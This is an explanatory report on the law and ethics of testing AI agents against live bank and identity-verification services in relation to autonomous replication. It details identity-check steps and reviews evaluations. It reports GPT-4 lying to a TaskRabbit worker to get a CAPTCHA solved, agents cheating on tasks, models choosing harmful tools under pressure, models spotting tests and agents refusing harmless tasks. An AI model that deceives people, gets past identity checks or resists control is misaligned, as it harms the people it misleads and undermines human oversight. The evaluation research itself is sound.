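# Legal and ethical limits on testing AI agents against live financial and identity services

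## What is a live test, and what does it touch?

In a live test, an AI agent acts on a service's production systems, which handle real customers, money and records. For example, the agent might apply for a real bank account or submit real documents to an identity service for a real check. Laws, contract terms and ethical duties all discourage live tests, and evaluators, the people at AI companies, government institutes and research groups who measure what AI systems can do, mostly avoid them. Instead, they give the agent an imitation bank or payment firm and see how far it gets.

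### Agents, money and copies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "AI agents" for systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design. A language model only produces text, so developers pair it with a second program, the scaffolding, which sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes down its chosen action, and the scaffolding carries it out, for example by running a command or operating a web browser. The scaffolding then adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model for the next step. An agent with a browser can therefore work through a sign-up page one field at a time, much as a person does.

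The main reason to test this is concern about autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains money and computing power and runs copies of itself without human help. Kinniment and colleagues, at the evaluation group METR, gave a working definition. The system must be able to make money, turn money or other resources into more computing power, install its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and scaffolding on new machines, improve itself, and notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another. They deliberately did not require it to be able to steal its own weights from its developer, because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful after a leak or theft. They worried that it would be hard to estimate an upper limit on the harm such a system might do, since one would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over years. In 2023, their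 own agents completed only the easiest of twelve test tasks.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent's economics as two loops. In the first, the agent receives payments and spends them on running the model, storage and fees, while keeping a reserve against bad stretches. In the second, which starts once its savings exceed a replication budget, the agent rents another machine, for example from a cloud service, and copies itself there. Every purchase needs a seller willing to deal with the agent, and sellers may require an account or an identity check.

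The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treated those checks as a real obstacle. Based on evidence published before December 2025, it found that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing an identity check to get cloud computing. That finding may not last, as the report also estimated that the length of tasks agents can handle alone had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. By May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) was citing a doubling time of roughly four months.

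A bank account is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for a model to replicate. A model that copies itself onto machines it has broken into does not need one. Nor does a model that holds cryptocurrency, since controlling a crypto wallet requires the keys, not a verified name. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cautions that although a wallet lets an agent pay without a human approving each transaction, the agent's operators can still shut down the model or the servers it runs on. A bank account is still the usual way into the ordinary economy, and a refusal at the identity check is a barrier that works even if the AI's developer has made mistakes.

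Evaluators also have some reason to consider what agents would do with the ability. In May 2026 the podcaster Robert Wiblin discussed a METR report on possible rogue deployments, or agents running inside AI companies without permission. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that the UK AI Security Institute tests models for self-replication because it regards the ability as an early step towards escaping human control, and that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed it as a capability to track.

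### One sign-up from start to finish

When a person opens an account online with a US bank, the bank must check their identity. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) explains that banks must do this because governments want to keep criminals and terrorists from moving money anonymously, and that Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards on money laundering, calls on financial institutions to verify who their clients are. In the United States, the duty comes from section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which banking agencies and FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, put into effect through a joint regulation.

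The Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks* sets the minimum. With narrow exceptions, a bank must obtain a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. It must then verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time, well enough to form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". The rule mostly leaves it to the bank to decide how to do this. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the process in more detail. This standard is for federal agencies and voluntary for everyone else, so a given bank may do things differently.

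The applicant first enters an email address and a phone number, and the provider sends a code to each. Under the NIST standard, a code has at least six digits and expires after ten minutes if sent to a phone, or 24 hours if sent by email. Returning the code shows little more than that the applicant can read messages sent there. The standard also recommends checking how long the phone account has existed and whether the number has recently moved to another user or device. These checks use the phone company's records.

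The next step is a photograph of a passport or driving licence. A bank can outsource this step to an identity vendor, a company that sells such checks to other businesses. The payments company Stripe is one, and its *Verification checks* lists document, selfie, ID number, address and phone checks. Stripe checks documents using AI models, automated analysis and human reviewers. Its software compares the image with a database of known fraudulent templates and, where it can, decodes the barcode to check it against the printed text.

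The provider then has to check with outside sources whether the details belong to a real person. It may ask the body that issued the document, such as a state motor vehicle department. The banking rule also allows a comparison with the files of a consumer reporting agency, or credit bureau, which keeps records of people's borrowing. NIST's standard adds a check that the applicant is not listed as dead.

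Someone other than the owner can present a genuine document, so the applicant takes a selfie and the vendor compares it with the photograph on the document. A liveness check also measures physical features or reactions to judge whether a living person, rather than a photograph or a screen, is in front of the camera. Temoshok and colleagues set limits for both. The face comparison may wrongly match two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons, and the defences against impostors must let through fewer than 7% of the attacks in testing. According to Stripe's *Insights*, Stripe reports liveness as a level of risk and raises a flag when a selfie matches one from an earlier verification but the document data differ. The system therefore compares a new face with the faces of people who signed up before.

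Meanwhile the provider scores the application for risk. NIST recommends using inputs such as device characteristics, the network address, the pace of activity and records of past fraud. Its standard also requires protection against automated attacks and names bot detection as one way to provide it. A researcher's agent may look much like a criminal's script at this point, since both are software filling in a form.

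Some cases go to a human. Stripe's *Review tools* suggests a business might review a verification by hand if the document comes from an unexpected country or the customer reports a mistake. NIST's standard also provides for trained staff to meet the applicant over video. If the bank still cannot tell who the customer is, its procedures should cover when to refuse or close the account and when to file a suspicious activity report with the authorities.

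An account that passes all this is still empty. The customer might fund it from an account at another bank, and one way to prove ownership of that account is a micro-deposit. This step involves the second bank because the provider sends a tiny sum to the account there, and the customer reports the amount.

The first payment comes next, perhaps by card in an online shop. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries the request between the shop's bank and the bank that issued the card. The shop learns very little about the buyer and relies on an identity check that someone else did. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that the shop verifies that the card is valid, while the issuing bank holds the link to a particular cardholder and discloses it only if legal process compels it to.

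The bank's duties continue after the account opens. It must compare the customer's name with government lists of known or suspected terrorists and keep the customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes. A companion rule, printed just before *Customer identification programs for banks, savings associations, credit unions* (2018) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires ongoing monitoring to identify and report suspicious transactions.

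This sequence does not provide for an applicant that is software. In NIST's standard, "person" means a natural person only. The banking rule also covers corporations, partnerships and trusts, but an agent is none of these. NIST began a standards initiative for agents in February 2026. That June, PYMNTS's trade-press report *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) found that no system yet existed at scale for verifying an agent's identity and what it may do. *How to Count AIs* proposes that agents taking economically significant actions should carry registered credentials, which businesses would have to verify. Until such a system exists, an agent that completes a bank's sign-up does so in the name of a real or invented person or company.

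Cloud providers, where a replicating agent would spend much of its money, also check customers, but the legal background is different. Bank-style identity checks for buyers of large-scale computing were still a proposal when *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) appeared.

### Three settings for a test

An evaluator who wants to put an agent through some or all of this has three settings to choose from.

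A mock service is an imitation that the evaluator builds and runs. The agent uses its normal model and scaffolding, but the bank, the money and the customers are simulated. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) took this approach with a network of self-copying software agents, running their unmodified code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and a marketplace for rented servers before any full-scale live deployment. A mock puts no outsider's money at risk, but the evaluator has to guess how strict the imitation identity check should be, and the result depends partly on that guess. The model may also notice that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

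A provider test mode is a practice version of a service that the provider offers, with no real money or identities. (Some people call this a sandbox, but that word is more useful for the isolated computing environment in which the agent runs.) The provider, rather than the evaluator, decides how the test mode responds, which removes some of the guesswork about forms and error messages. However, the provider's real fraud checks may not run in test mode.

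In a live test, the checks, reviewers, money and records are all real. Much of the law depends on whether the identity used is real or false.

Evaluators can also combine live and simulated elements. Kinniment and colleagues gave their agents real web access and real cloud accounts for some tasks, but intercepted the agents' phishing emails and wrote the replies themselves.

The early steps of a sign-up are easy to imitate. Fetching a six-digit code from an inbox is about the same task on a mock site as on a real one, but success is weak evidence that the agent could open an account. The liveness check, the risk score and the human reviewer are much more likely to stop it. An evaluator cannot readily copy these because they depend on reports of earlier frauds, the faces of earlier customers, the credit bureau's files and the judgement of experienced staff, which only the provider and its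 partners have.

A live test affects people and companies that mostly don't know it is happening. The identity verification vendor compares the test selfie with other people's faces, and may later compare the next applicant's face with the test selfie. If the agent enters a real person's details, the credit bureau searches that person's file. A reviewer who examines the test application has less time to help customers whose accounts are stuck. If the bank files a suspicious activity report, officials receive a lead about someone who may not exist. Funding the account and making a payment involve a second bank and a merchant, neither of which agreed to take part. The bank has to keep the applicant's details for five years after the account closes, even if the evaluator closes it the same day.

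## How have evaluators handled sign-up, payment and identity checks?

Evaluators usually open the bank or cloud account themselves and give the agent the password, so the test starts after any identity check. When a test includes a sign-up or payment, they tend to simulate the service or stop the agent just before the step that would have a real effect. Early practice was looser, and in one case a stranger helped an agent without knowing that the customer was software.

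### The 2023 METR study

Later evaluations followed the approach of a study by Kinniment and colleagues. METR, then called ARC Evals, built four agents for the study and gave them tasks ranging from looking something up on Wikipedia to phishing (tricking someone into revealing a password or other secret).

The real equipment included web access, an Amazon AWS cloud account, an email account, a debit card and an account with Twilio, a company that sends texts and places calls for other companies' software. For most tasks the researchers supplied login details, because the agents often failed to create accounts themselves. This was sensible for a study of many abilities, since an agent that gets stuck on the first form can't be tested on the rest of the task. But the study therefore provides little evidence about opening accounts, except that agents in 2023 often failed at it.

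The phishing target was a real student who had agreed to the test, though the researchers wrote the replies.

ARC Evals' *managing risks of our own work* describes supervision rules that required experimenters to stop a run if the agent was about to deal with a person who had not consented, or to do anything unethical or illegal. Experimenters approved each browser action individually, but sometimes let routine commands run several steps at once. The group acknowledged that a clever enough agent might disguise a harmful action to get it approved. It argued that the agents it had tested could not do this, but said that future ones might be able to.

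This kind of supervision is also harder to sustain as tasks get longer. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, one leading model took an average of 318 actions per task. A person could still approve each action, but would probably pay less attention by the end.

One of the 2023 browsing sessions ended at a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from software. This is a much weaker check than the ones a bank uses, because it doesn't establish who the visitor is.

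### The TaskRabbit worker

In an earlier test by the same group, which had access to early versions of GPT-4 before release, the model got past a CAPTCHA with a stranger's help. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) concluded that these versions were ineffective at replicating autonomously, and described the test as an illustration. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with the CAPTCHA. When the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse. It claimed to be a person with a vision impairment, and the worker sent the solution.

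According to ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, researchers told the agent in its prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a person to open an account for it with a CAPTCHA-solving service. The researchers had already given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name, a phone number, an email address and a debit card with a $250 balance. ARC Evals had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher typed and clicked as the agent instructed and described each page to it in text.

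The agent wrote the job description, chose a worker from the list and composed the messages. The worker opened the account, but when the agent tried to log in, it faced another CAPTCHA. It planned to give the puzzle to another copy of itself, but the researcher replaced its reasoning with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and the agent went back to the worker. The worker asked about robots later, and the model thought of the lie without a hint.

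The agent then left a five-star review and added a 10% tip to a bill of $28.64. The puzzle had timed out by the time the agent returned to the login page with the worker's latest answer. The researcher ended the session because they did not want to press the worker further, so the agent never got into the account.

The episode is fair evidence that GPT-4 could produce a convincing lie at the right moment in a short chat. It is poor evidence about sign-up, because one person opened the account and another did the browsing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also stresses how much the researchers helped. However, it misleadingly describes the model as working within a tightly constrained sandbox, when the website, the worker and the bill were all real.

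The worker had not agreed to take part in the test. ARC Evals later called the worker an "unknowing human" and noted that the guidelines of the later study did not apply to the test. Those guidelines would have required the experimenter to stop before the first message or play the worker's part. The harm was small, since the worker got paid, but the worker spent part of an evening helping a fictitious customer.

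CAPTCHAs have become a weaker barrier since then. *HLL* (2026) tested agents on ten families of interactive CAPTCHA. The strongest model did well overall on clean pages, but most agents were still far from reliable.

### Tests by the AI companies

Google and OpenAI later ran tests of this kind themselves. For the first Gemini models, Google DeepMind used tasks related to acquiring resources and self-improvement, drawing on the work of Kinniment and colleagues. *Gemini* (2023) reported that the agents were not close to succeeding on most of them. Because that result covers quite different abilities, it is not a finding about identity checks or payments in particular.

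According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI gave GPT-4o access to a working account with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for one task in which the agent had to load an open-source language model there and get it running. The model scored 0% across 100 trials of the replication tasks, although it completed some of the smaller steps. Because the agent started with an account, the task did not test whether it could open or pay for one. This mattered little in 2024, because the agent failed anyway, but for an agent that can do the technical work, those steps could decide whether it can replicate.

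At least one company no longer treats replication as a separate risk. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists four areas that Google's safety framework examines: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cybersecurity; machine learning research; and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The list does not include self-proliferation, Google's earlier name for this group of tests. An agent's skill at breaking into computers would still fall under cybersecurity, but its ability to open an account in the ordinary way does not clearly fit any of the four areas.

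### Real money and a pretend victim

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024), a university study, tested whether a voice agent built on GPT-4o could carry out the actions involved in common telephone scams. The tests used real services, including Bank of America, Gmail, Instagram, Google Play and a cryptocurrency wallet. The researchers themselves played a victim who believed whatever the caller said.

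The researchers ran each of five scams five times, and nine of the 25 attempts succeeded. The bank transfer worked once in five attempts, and the researchers confirmed that the money had moved. Many failures happened because the agent misheard a username or password, and others because the bank's website was complicated.

The paper does not state whose accounts these were. Because a researcher played the victim, the accounts probably belonged to the team or were borrowed. If so, they were close to controlled accounts, which are real accounts that an evaluator owns or borrows and uses only for testing under agreed limits. The paper's discussion of ethics covers whether publishing the work would help criminals and explains why the researchers kept their code private. It does not mention whether Bank of America knew about the test, or whether the bank's fraud systems or staff had to respond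 to it.

The study also tested less than its title suggests. Fang and colleagues deliberately left out persuasion, which is most of the work in a real scam. The agent did not open an account, so it never faced a bank's checks on new customers. It moved money out of an account that a person had already opened, with that person's full cooperation. This still seems to be one of the few published results in which an agent moved real money through a real bank.

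### Where tests stop now

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on live websites but stops their final submissions from taking effect. It has 153 everyday tasks, such as making purchases and submitting applications, on 144 websites. For each task, a person first works through the site and identifies the final browser request that would place the order or submit the form. When the agent later sends a matching request, the evaluators' software records it and blocks it before it reaches the website. The evaluators can then check what the agent would have submitted.

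The block on the final request worked every time when people ran through the 153 tasks. Zhang and colleagues say it protects these tasks but does not guarantee that an agent can browse safely in general. Everything before that request still reaches the real site, including searches, logins and form-filling.

ClawBench left out tasks where its method would not work, including real payments with no safe stopping point, mandatory codes sent to a phone, government ID checks, and any task with irreversible effects along the way. Most of a bank sign-up falls into these categories. Blocking the request makes an identity check hard to carry out, because the provider has to receive the document before it can examine it. ClawBench can show that an agent fills in a form correctly, but the test ends before the provider makes its decision.

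Its results still give some evidence about how agents perform on real websites. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%, far below such models' scores on established benchmarks. Websites' bot defences often stopped the agents. Some agents also refused harmless tasks on safety grounds or gave up just before the last step, so a low score does not always mean that the model lacked the skill.

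Other benchmarks replace the websites altogether. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 long tasks that run on 31 websites hosted by the evaluators, including imitations of email, banking and team chat. In one task, the agent files an expense claim and has to trace an order through an imitation inbox and an imitation Chase bank account. The agent uses the bank's website only to look up information, and the customer already has an account.

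Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built copies of more than 50 services, including PayPal and the share-trading app Robinhood, to test whether an attacker could trick or direct an agent into doing harm, such as making a payment that its user never approved. Their software checks the state of the copied service to see whether the payment went through. This is a good design for their question, but it provides little evidence about whether PayPal would have accepted the agent as a customer.

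Benchmarks that test replication directly also avoid the financial steps. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on five tasks, the most demanding of which asked an agent to copy itself into a neighbouring container, a sealed-off environment on the evaluators' own system. The models completed 26 of 40 attempts. The benchmark does not cover getting money or buying computing power, both of which the paper describes as central to more persistent forms of replication. A high score therefore shows only that an agent can copy itself when it already has computing power available.

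*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested what a model would choose to do rather than what it could do. Models were given two simulated tools for the same job, one safe and one harmful, and were warned against using the harmful one. The safe tool then kept returning errors while the pressure to finish grew, for instance through a deadline or a shortage of resources. Across four risk areas, including self-proliferation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79% for choosing the harmful tool under pressure. Using a real bank would add little to a test like this, because the researchers wanted the result not to depend on the model's ability. However, a model might choose differently if it believed the tools were real.

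### The reasons evaluators give

METR has the strictest ethical rule. Its *Desiderata*, a guide for people who design test tasks, requires that the agent do nothing dangerous, illegal or unethical in the real world. As an example, it labels a task in which an agent attacks a flaw in a live website "Unethical and illegal", and suggests using a flawed website on the tester's own machine instead. An isolated environment is only a preference, so the rule does not exclude a live test that is lawful and harms nobody. The guide does not name any law or discuss whether opening a bank account for a test would be acceptable.

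Other evaluators talk more about consequences than about law. Chen and colleagues wanted to study attacks without real-world effects. Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep orders, applications and reservations from reaching the companies' servers. Both aims are ethical in a broad sense, but any careful engineer would share them, and they do not determine who would have to give permission for a live test.

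Evaluators write more about practical reasons. The most common is that a test should run the same way every time. Websites change their layout, remove features or shut down, so scores from March and June may not be comparable. For this reason, METR prefers to run imitations of online services on the test machine. Evaluators can also reset a mock service. A real bank may keep a record of an agent's failed application for an account, and the next agent to apply with the same details would then face a different test. On the platform built by Chen and colleagues, evaluators can return every service to a chosen state, replay a run exactly and run many tests at once.

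A mock service also gives evaluators better records. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), the mock services run outside the agent's sandbox and log every request, so evaluators do not have to rely on the agent's own account. A real bank owns the equivalent log, and an evaluator who has no arrangement with the bank sees only what a customer sees, which may be a short message that the application was unsuccessful. From that message, the evaluator would struggle to tell whether the agent had failed the face comparison, looked like a bot or made a typing mistake.

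METR advises against tasks that need someone to play the victim in every run, and is unlikely to accept tests of persuasion because they are difficult to score objectively. It also prefers tasks that look harmless, since a model may refuse one that looks like a crime, and the evaluator then learns nothing about its ability. This is a particular problem when testing identity checks, because an agent might decline to submit false details, and its refusal would reflect its training more than the strength of the check.

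Mocks can take a lot of work and money, however. Chen and colleagues spent more than 16,000 expert hours over 20 months on their platform and benchmark, plus $120,000 on access to models. Raizada and colleagues left money out entirely because they considered financial access and outside purchasing too complex to simulate, not because of any law or ethical rule.

Avoiding live sites for practical reasons can make a test less informative about identity checks. *OSWorld 2.0* uses its own websites partly to avoid the blocks that real sites put up against bots. This helps when testing office work, because the blocks would hide what the agent can do, but it removes a large part of what an evaluator needs to measure when testing whether an agent can open an account.

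METR's advice has a similar effect. METR does not want all of its tasks to depend on a single obstacle such as authentication, because a small improvement in the agent could then cause a sudden jump in its score. This is reasonable if the aim is a smooth measure of general ability. METR's *Resources*, an early collection of tasks and guidelines, says its tasks measure something like the ability to do engineering and research at a professional level, and acknowledges that they are not closely tied to particular threats. But if the same few kinds of check protect many real accounts, an agent's ability to get into them may well jump suddenly. An agent could improve steadily at everything METR measures while failing every bank's checks, and then start passing them after one small advance.

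Permission from a bank could address the legal risk and give evaluators access to the bank's logs. But the website would still change, a human reviewer might still decide differently on a different day, and someone would still have to clean up the records after each run.

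## When are false details given to a bank or identity service fraud?

In the United States, an evaluator who has an agent apply for a bank account in an invented name probably commits a federal crime, even if the bank loses nothing. The crime may not be fraud, because the federal fraud statutes cover schemes to get someone's money or property by deceiving them, and it is not clear that an empty account is property. Other statutes prohibit lying to a bank or making a false identity document, whatever the person hoped to gain. Using a consenting employee's real details raises far fewer problems. A bank's written approval removes most, but not all, of the problems with using an invented identity.

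No US court appears to have ruled on a test in which an AI agent applied for an account, so these conclusions rest on the wording of the statutes and on cases about other kinds of deception.

### False statements and false documents

Section 1014 of the federal criminal code is the offence that most easily fits a false application. The U.S. Code's *Loan and credit applications generally; renewals and discounts; crop insurance* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly make a false statement to influence any of a long list of institutions, including federally insured banks. The prosecutor has to prove that the statement was false, that the person knew it was false, and that they made it to influence what the bank did.

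Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *False Statement to a Bank or Other Federally Insured Institution*, the prosecutor does not have to prove that the bank was misled or exposed to any risk of loss. The lie does not have to be material either, which roughly means important enough to affect the bank's decision. The Justice Department's *Elements of Offense of False Statements* adds that the bank need not have relied on the lie. An evaluator therefore cannot defend a false name by saying that nobody meant the bank to lose money, or that the bank spotted the name and turned the agent away.

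It is unclear whether section 1014 covers an ordinary deposit account, since its title refers to loans and credit. The District of Massachusetts' *Making a False Statement or Report*, another model instruction, lists "application" separately from "loan", which suggests a broader reading. The section clearly covers an application for a credit card or an overdraft. A payment company or an identity vendor may not be on the list of institutions, but a false document sent to a vendor might still count if the sender's purpose was to influence the bank that hired the vendor.

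A separate statute covers identity documents. Section 1028 in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime to knowingly produce a false identification document without lawful authority. Such a document is of a kind commonly accepted as identification, and either falsely appears to come from a government or has been altered to deceive. The maximum sentence for producing a fake driving licence is 15 years. The ban on producing these documents does not mention fraud or loss, so an evaluator could commit the offence before the agent uploads anything. The offence requires some effect on interstate or foreign commerce, but sending a document electronically can meet that requirement.

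Section 1028 could also matter for mock services. An evaluator who makes realistic state driving licences for an imitation identity check deceives nobody, but still produces documents that look as if a state issued them. Licences from an invented country should avoid the problem. The section exempts authorised law enforcement and intelligence work, but not research, and it punishes attempts as severely as completed offences.

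A third statute covers Social Security numbers, which most Americans give a bank as their identification number. Under 42 U.S.C. 408(a)(7)(B), a person commits a felony by falsely representing, with intent to deceive, that a number is the one the government assigned to them or to someone else. The law applies whether or not the person wants something of value. Entering an invented number on a bank application fits this description well.

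### Fraud and the question of property

Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property through false pretences, carried out using interstate communications such as the internet. The U.S. Code's *Fraud by wire, radio, or television* (2021) also covers someone who intends to devise such a scheme and uses those communications to carry it out. The U.S. Code's *Bank fraud* (2023) prohibits schemes to defraud a financial institution or to obtain money or property in its custody by false pretences. It also covers attempts, and the maximum penalty is 30 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

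An evaluator could not safely defend against either by arguing that the test left the bank no worse off. The Supreme Court has rejected that defence twice in the past decade.

Lawrence Shaw obtained the account numbers of Stanley Hsu, a Bank of America customer, and used them to move Hsu's money to accounts that Shaw could reach. No bank lost money, and Shaw argued that he had meant to cheat Hsu rather than the bank. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Shaw v. United States* (2016). A bank ordinarily owns the money its customers deposit, so taking money from Hsu's account also took property from the bank. The statute did not require that the bank lose money or that Shaw intend it to. The government also did not have to prove that his purpose was to harm the bank's property interest, because it was enough that he knew what he was doing.

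However, the justices also agreed that a scheme must both deceive the bank and deprive it of something of value. The trial judge's instructions might have allowed the jury to convict Shaw for deception alone, so the Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court to consider that point. An evaluator whose agent only deceives a bank could rely on this part of the decision.

The second case concerned a painting company that won contracts to restore a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. Government rules required it to use a disadvantaged business for part of the work. Its manager, Stamatios Kousisis, promised to buy about $6.4 million of paint supplies from one, but used that business only to pass invoices along. The painting was satisfactory, and the company argued that the state had got what it paid for. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), all nine Supreme Court justices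 agreed that the wire fraud convictions should stand. The majority reasoned that someone who lies to get money has still obtained it, even if they give something of equal value in return. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) describes the injury to victims of such schemes as spending money in reliance on lies.

The Supreme Court limited what counts as federal fraud in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), a case about rigged bidding for state development projects in New York. Prosecutors had argued that the builder, Louis Ciminelli, deprived the body awarding the contracts of information it needed to decide how to use its assets. The Court held that such information is not property and reversed the judgment against him. It reasoned that treating this information as property could make almost any deceptive act a federal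 crime.

Suppose an agent opens an account in a false name and leaves it empty. The bank lacks accurate information about its customer, but after *Ciminelli* that is not a loss of property. The bank may also have spent staff time on the application and paid a vendor to check the identity document. But the Supreme Court repeated in *Kousisis* that getting the victim's money or property must be an aim of the scheme and not an "incidental byproduct", and making the bank pay for an identity check is not the aim of such a test. A prosecutor could reply that the account itself is valuable because it comes with a card and the ability to make payments. The evaluator seems to have the better argument, but no decision settles the question.

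The evaluator's position is worse if the account gives access to the bank's money through an overdraft, a credit limit or a bonus for new customers. Repaying the money later would not help, just as doing the painting well did not help Kousisis.

It seems a stretch to call it fraud when an agent withdraws $100 that the evaluator deposited. Customers have a right to withdraw their deposits, and most people would say the evaluator had only got its own money back. But neither *Shaw* nor *Kousisis* rules out fraud here. Under *Shaw*, the $100 normally belonged to the bank while it was in the account, and under *Kousisis*, it would not matter that the bank had received the same amount first. It would also be awkward for evaluators to say that the money was incidental, because they run these tests to find out whether an agent can get hold of money.

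Unlike section 1014, the fraud statutes require the lie to be material. The majority in *Kousisis* left the exact standard open. Under the traditional test, a lie is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it, or if the speaker knows or should know that the listener would. The government proposed a narrower test that requires the lie to go to the essence of the bargain. Justice Clarence Thomas doubted that the painters' lie would meet that test, since the contracts were for repairing bridges. He also argued that a regulatory requirement does not become material just because it appears in a contract.

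An evaluator might make the same argument about identity checks, which banks carry out partly because the law requires them to. The argument would probably fail, because a bank also needs to know who its customer is to lend, recover debts and pay the right person. A false name is likely to be material under either test.

Lies told to an identity vendor are harder to classify. The vendor is usually not a bank, but a lie told to someone other than the bank can still be part of bank fraud. In *Shaw*, the Supreme Court gave the example of a shopper who lies to a cashier to pay with a bank's money. A false selfie sent to a vendor could be bank fraud too if the aim was to get money from the bank. If an evaluator tests only the vendor and receives only a "verified" result, it is hard to identify any money or property the evaluator obtained. *Kousisis* treats a gaming licence obtained from the government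 by trickery as outside the wire fraud statute. A private company's approval is not a government licence, but there is a similar argument for excluding it.

### Using another person's identity

The penalties increase if the details belong to a real person. Aggravated identity theft, under section 1028A, adds a mandatory two years in prison to the sentence for certain other felonies if the person committing them knowingly uses someone else's "means of identification" without lawful authority. Section 1028 defines this term as a name or number that can identify a specific individual, and it includes biometric data such as fingerprints. The qualifying felonies include most of those in the U.S. Code's chapter on fraud and false statements, which contains section 1014. An evaluator who has committed none of the qualifying felonies has not committed aggravated identity theft.

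The evaluator also has to know that the person is real. Ignacio Flores-Figueroa, a Mexican citizen working in the United States, first gave his employer an invented name and numbers that belonged to nobody. Six years later he presented cards in his own name, but with numbers that belonged to other people. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew the numbers were other people's. The government objected that this would often be hard to prove, since a person buying false papers may not care where the numbers came from. The majority replied that proof is usually easy in classic identity theft, such as using a stranger's details to get into their bank account.

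An evaluator who makes up a nine-digit number is not guilty of aggravated identity theft just because the number turns out to be someone's. The mistake may still harm that person. If the evaluator learns of the match and uses the number again, they can no longer argue that they didn't know it belonged to someone.

The most recent case narrowed what counts as using an identity. David Dubin submitted a claim to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, that contained false statements about a patient's treatment. Prosecutors treated this as aggravated identity theft because the patient's identifying details were on the claim and had helped the fraud. In *Dubin v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that the use of the identity must be at the crux of what makes the conduct criminal. Willamette Law Online's *Dubin v. United States* (2023) summarises the decision as requiring that the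 means of identification itself be used in a way that is "fraudulent or deceptive".

This protects someone who lies about a price or a service but names the customer correctly. It would give little protection to an evaluator whose agent opens an account in a stranger's name, because the lie is then about who the customer is.

### The same application in three versions

In this example, an agent applies online for an ordinary account at a federally insured US bank. It enters a name, date of birth, address and Social Security number, and uploads a driving licence and a selfie. The evaluator knows in advance what the agent will submit. The table shows how the offences apply if the applicant is (a) an invented person, (b) a consenting employee whose application doesn't mention the agent, or (c) a test identity that the bank has approved in writing.

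| Offence | (a) Invented person | (b) Consenting employee | (c) Approved test identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement to a bank (1014) | Met, if the section covers deposit accounts | Absent, unless an answer on the form is false | Probably absent |
| Bank fraud (1344) and wire fraud (1343) | Deception met; property doubtful until the bank provides money | Deception doubtful; property doubtful | Absent as regards the bank |
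| False identity document (1028) | Met, if the evaluator made the licence | Absent | Doubtful, if the evaluator made the licence |
| Aggravated identity theft (1028A) | Absent, unless the evaluator knows that a detail belongs to a real person | Absent without another listed felony; otherwise doubtful | Absent, unless the details belong to a real person |
| False Social Security number (42 U.S.C. 408) | Probably met | Absent | Doubtful |

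The first version is the most dangerous. Its main risk comes from the evaluator telling a bank several things it knows are false, rather than from the fraud statutes, and would remain even if a court decided that an empty account was not property.

In the second version, everything the agent enters about the employee is true. People already let browsers fill in their names and addresses, and these statutes don't require customers to type the details themselves. But the bank may also ask whether the applicant is opening the account for their own use, and a "yes" is false when the evaluator will control the account and its money. If the form asks the applicant to confirm that they are completing it personally, that answer is false too. An employee who sits in front of the camera for the selfie makes no false claim, but an artificial video of the same employee would falsely represent that a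 live person was there, even with the right name on the application.

If the form has no questions about any of this, the evaluator has only failed to mention the agent. Section 1014 covers false statements and reports, and silence is hard to describe as either. The fraud statutes refer more broadly to false pretences, so a prosecutor might argue that submitting the form implied that a person was applying. It would then matter whether the bank cared that the applicant was an agent. In his *Kousisis* opinion, Thomas pointed out that if the government regularly pays claims it knows break a rule, this is strong evidence that the rule is not material. By the same reasoning, a bank that knowingly accepts forms completed by customers' software would struggle to claim that the use of an agent mattered to it, while a bank that uses bot detection to block such software would have a much better case.

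The employee's consent to the use of their details helps, but it may not rule out identity theft if the application contains false answers. In *Flores-Figueroa*, the Supreme Court did not need to decide whether a person can give someone else "lawful authority" to use their details for an unlawful purpose. An employee who knows the answers are false could also be part of a conspiracy.

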